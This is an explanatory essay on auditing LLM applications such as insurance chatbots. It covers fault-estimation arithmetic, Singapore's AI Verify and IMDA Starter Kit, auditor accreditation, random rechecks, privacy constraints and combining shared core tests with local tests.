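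A better experiment would have the deployer test first and seal its list of faults before the outside firm starts. Suppose the deployer finds 20 faults and the outside firm finds 15, with ten on both lists. The outside firm has added five. If the two searches were independent, there would be about 20 × 15/10, or 30, faults in total. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five would remain undiscovered. If some faults are much easier to find than others, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, and the true number remaining will be higher.

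Giving the same application to two outside firms would show whether their results agree. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result. They also asked for accreditation of testing firms. Several of these requests came from firms that sell testing, which might benefit if accreditation kept out cheaper competitors, but deployers would also find it easier to compare offers.

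### From four risks to five

The 2025 consultation version of IMDA's Starter Kit covered four risks:

- hallucination, where the application makes up information
- undesirable content
- disclosure of data
- vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

The 2026 version has a broader category for inaccuracy and adds biased decisions. The addition makes sense for an application that helps choose job applicants, but a deployer that followed the earlier list might never have tested for biased decisions. Any shared list will have gaps like this, which is a good reason to revise it regularly.

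In 2026, Britain also took steps towards a larger market for outside testing. Alongside its risk toolkit, the government has a roadmap for making third-party AI assurance a more established profession, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. A related analysis identifies the security of AI agents as needing more research. Training more auditors will help less if researchers haven't worked out what the auditors should test.

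### Cost, access and the shortage of assessors

Good audits cost more than bad ones. The central fund in Gujarat paid almost twice the old average fee, and the repeat checks cost extra. A bank can probably afford a project like those in the Singapore pilot, but a small charity may not be able to. One testing firm's representative complained about the cost and complexity for organisations without much LLM expertise or a large security budget.

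Repeat checks may be cheaper for AI than for factories, because a second auditor can resend the same messages without visiting a site. They could also deter false reports without covering every audit. If an authority rechecks a random 20% of audits, an auditor who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck on all of them (0.8^10). However, the authority would need access to the same version of the application, because a model update could make an honest auditor's results look wrong.

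Privacy is a harder obstacle, because the insurer can't simply send thousands of customer conversations to a testing firm. It could remove names and policy numbers first, or let the auditor work on the insurer's computers. The auditor could also write the test messages and have the insurer run them, but would then need to confirm that the replies came from the live chatbot. One quick check would be to send a few of the messages through the public website and compare the replies.

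Low fees may partly explain the shortage of assessors. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more audit firms volunteered than the researchers needed once the fee covered the work. But higher fees can't instantly produce people who understand both medicine and language models, and the EU's system for designating AI assessors is late.

Accreditation alone will not guarantee quality. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and TÜV Rheinland was an official notified body. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors should therefore check their finished work as well as their staff and procedures.

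AI agents could do some of the auditing more cheaply, but then someone must check the agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, which found that the six largest accounting firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol lets AI systems gather evidence, but a named person must give the audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

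### Combining shared tests with local ones

A mixed design could use outside help where it is most valuable and leave routine testing to the deployer. A regulator or industry group would write a core set of tests for all insurance chatbots. These might include requests for another customer's claim, messages from suicidal customers, hidden instructions in an uploaded document, and questions about items the policy doesn't mention. An outside firm would adapt the tests to each insurer's policies and keep some cases secret.

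The insurer would add local tests based on its products and customers. To stop the insurer from picking only easy ones, the outside firm could draw a random sample from the call-centre transcripts and make sure small groups, such as people who mix languages, are well represented. The insurer's staff would help grade the answers, and the firm would record any disagreement.

The core and local tests need separate pass marks. Suppose the chatbot passes only 30 of 40 core tests (75%), but also passes all 160 easy local tests that the insurer adds. The combined score is 190 out of 200, or 95%. An insurer could hide poor performance on the most dangerous messages this way without deleting any core tests.

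The insurer could run both sets itself, except for the secret cases, after every change to the prompt or model. The outside firm would run the secret cases before launch and after major changes, and make occasional unannounced checks in between. Energy Star's 2011 rules similarly combined certification with later checks. For a tool that only tidies code, the insurer's own tests might be enough.

Under this arrangement, companies could easily tune their products to the core tests, so somebody would have to pay for new ones every year. An industry group might also write tests that its members' products already pass. Including patients' or consumers' organisations in the group would help, because they hear from people whom the tests have failed to protect. These organisations should be able to add a case even when the companies would prefer to leave it out.
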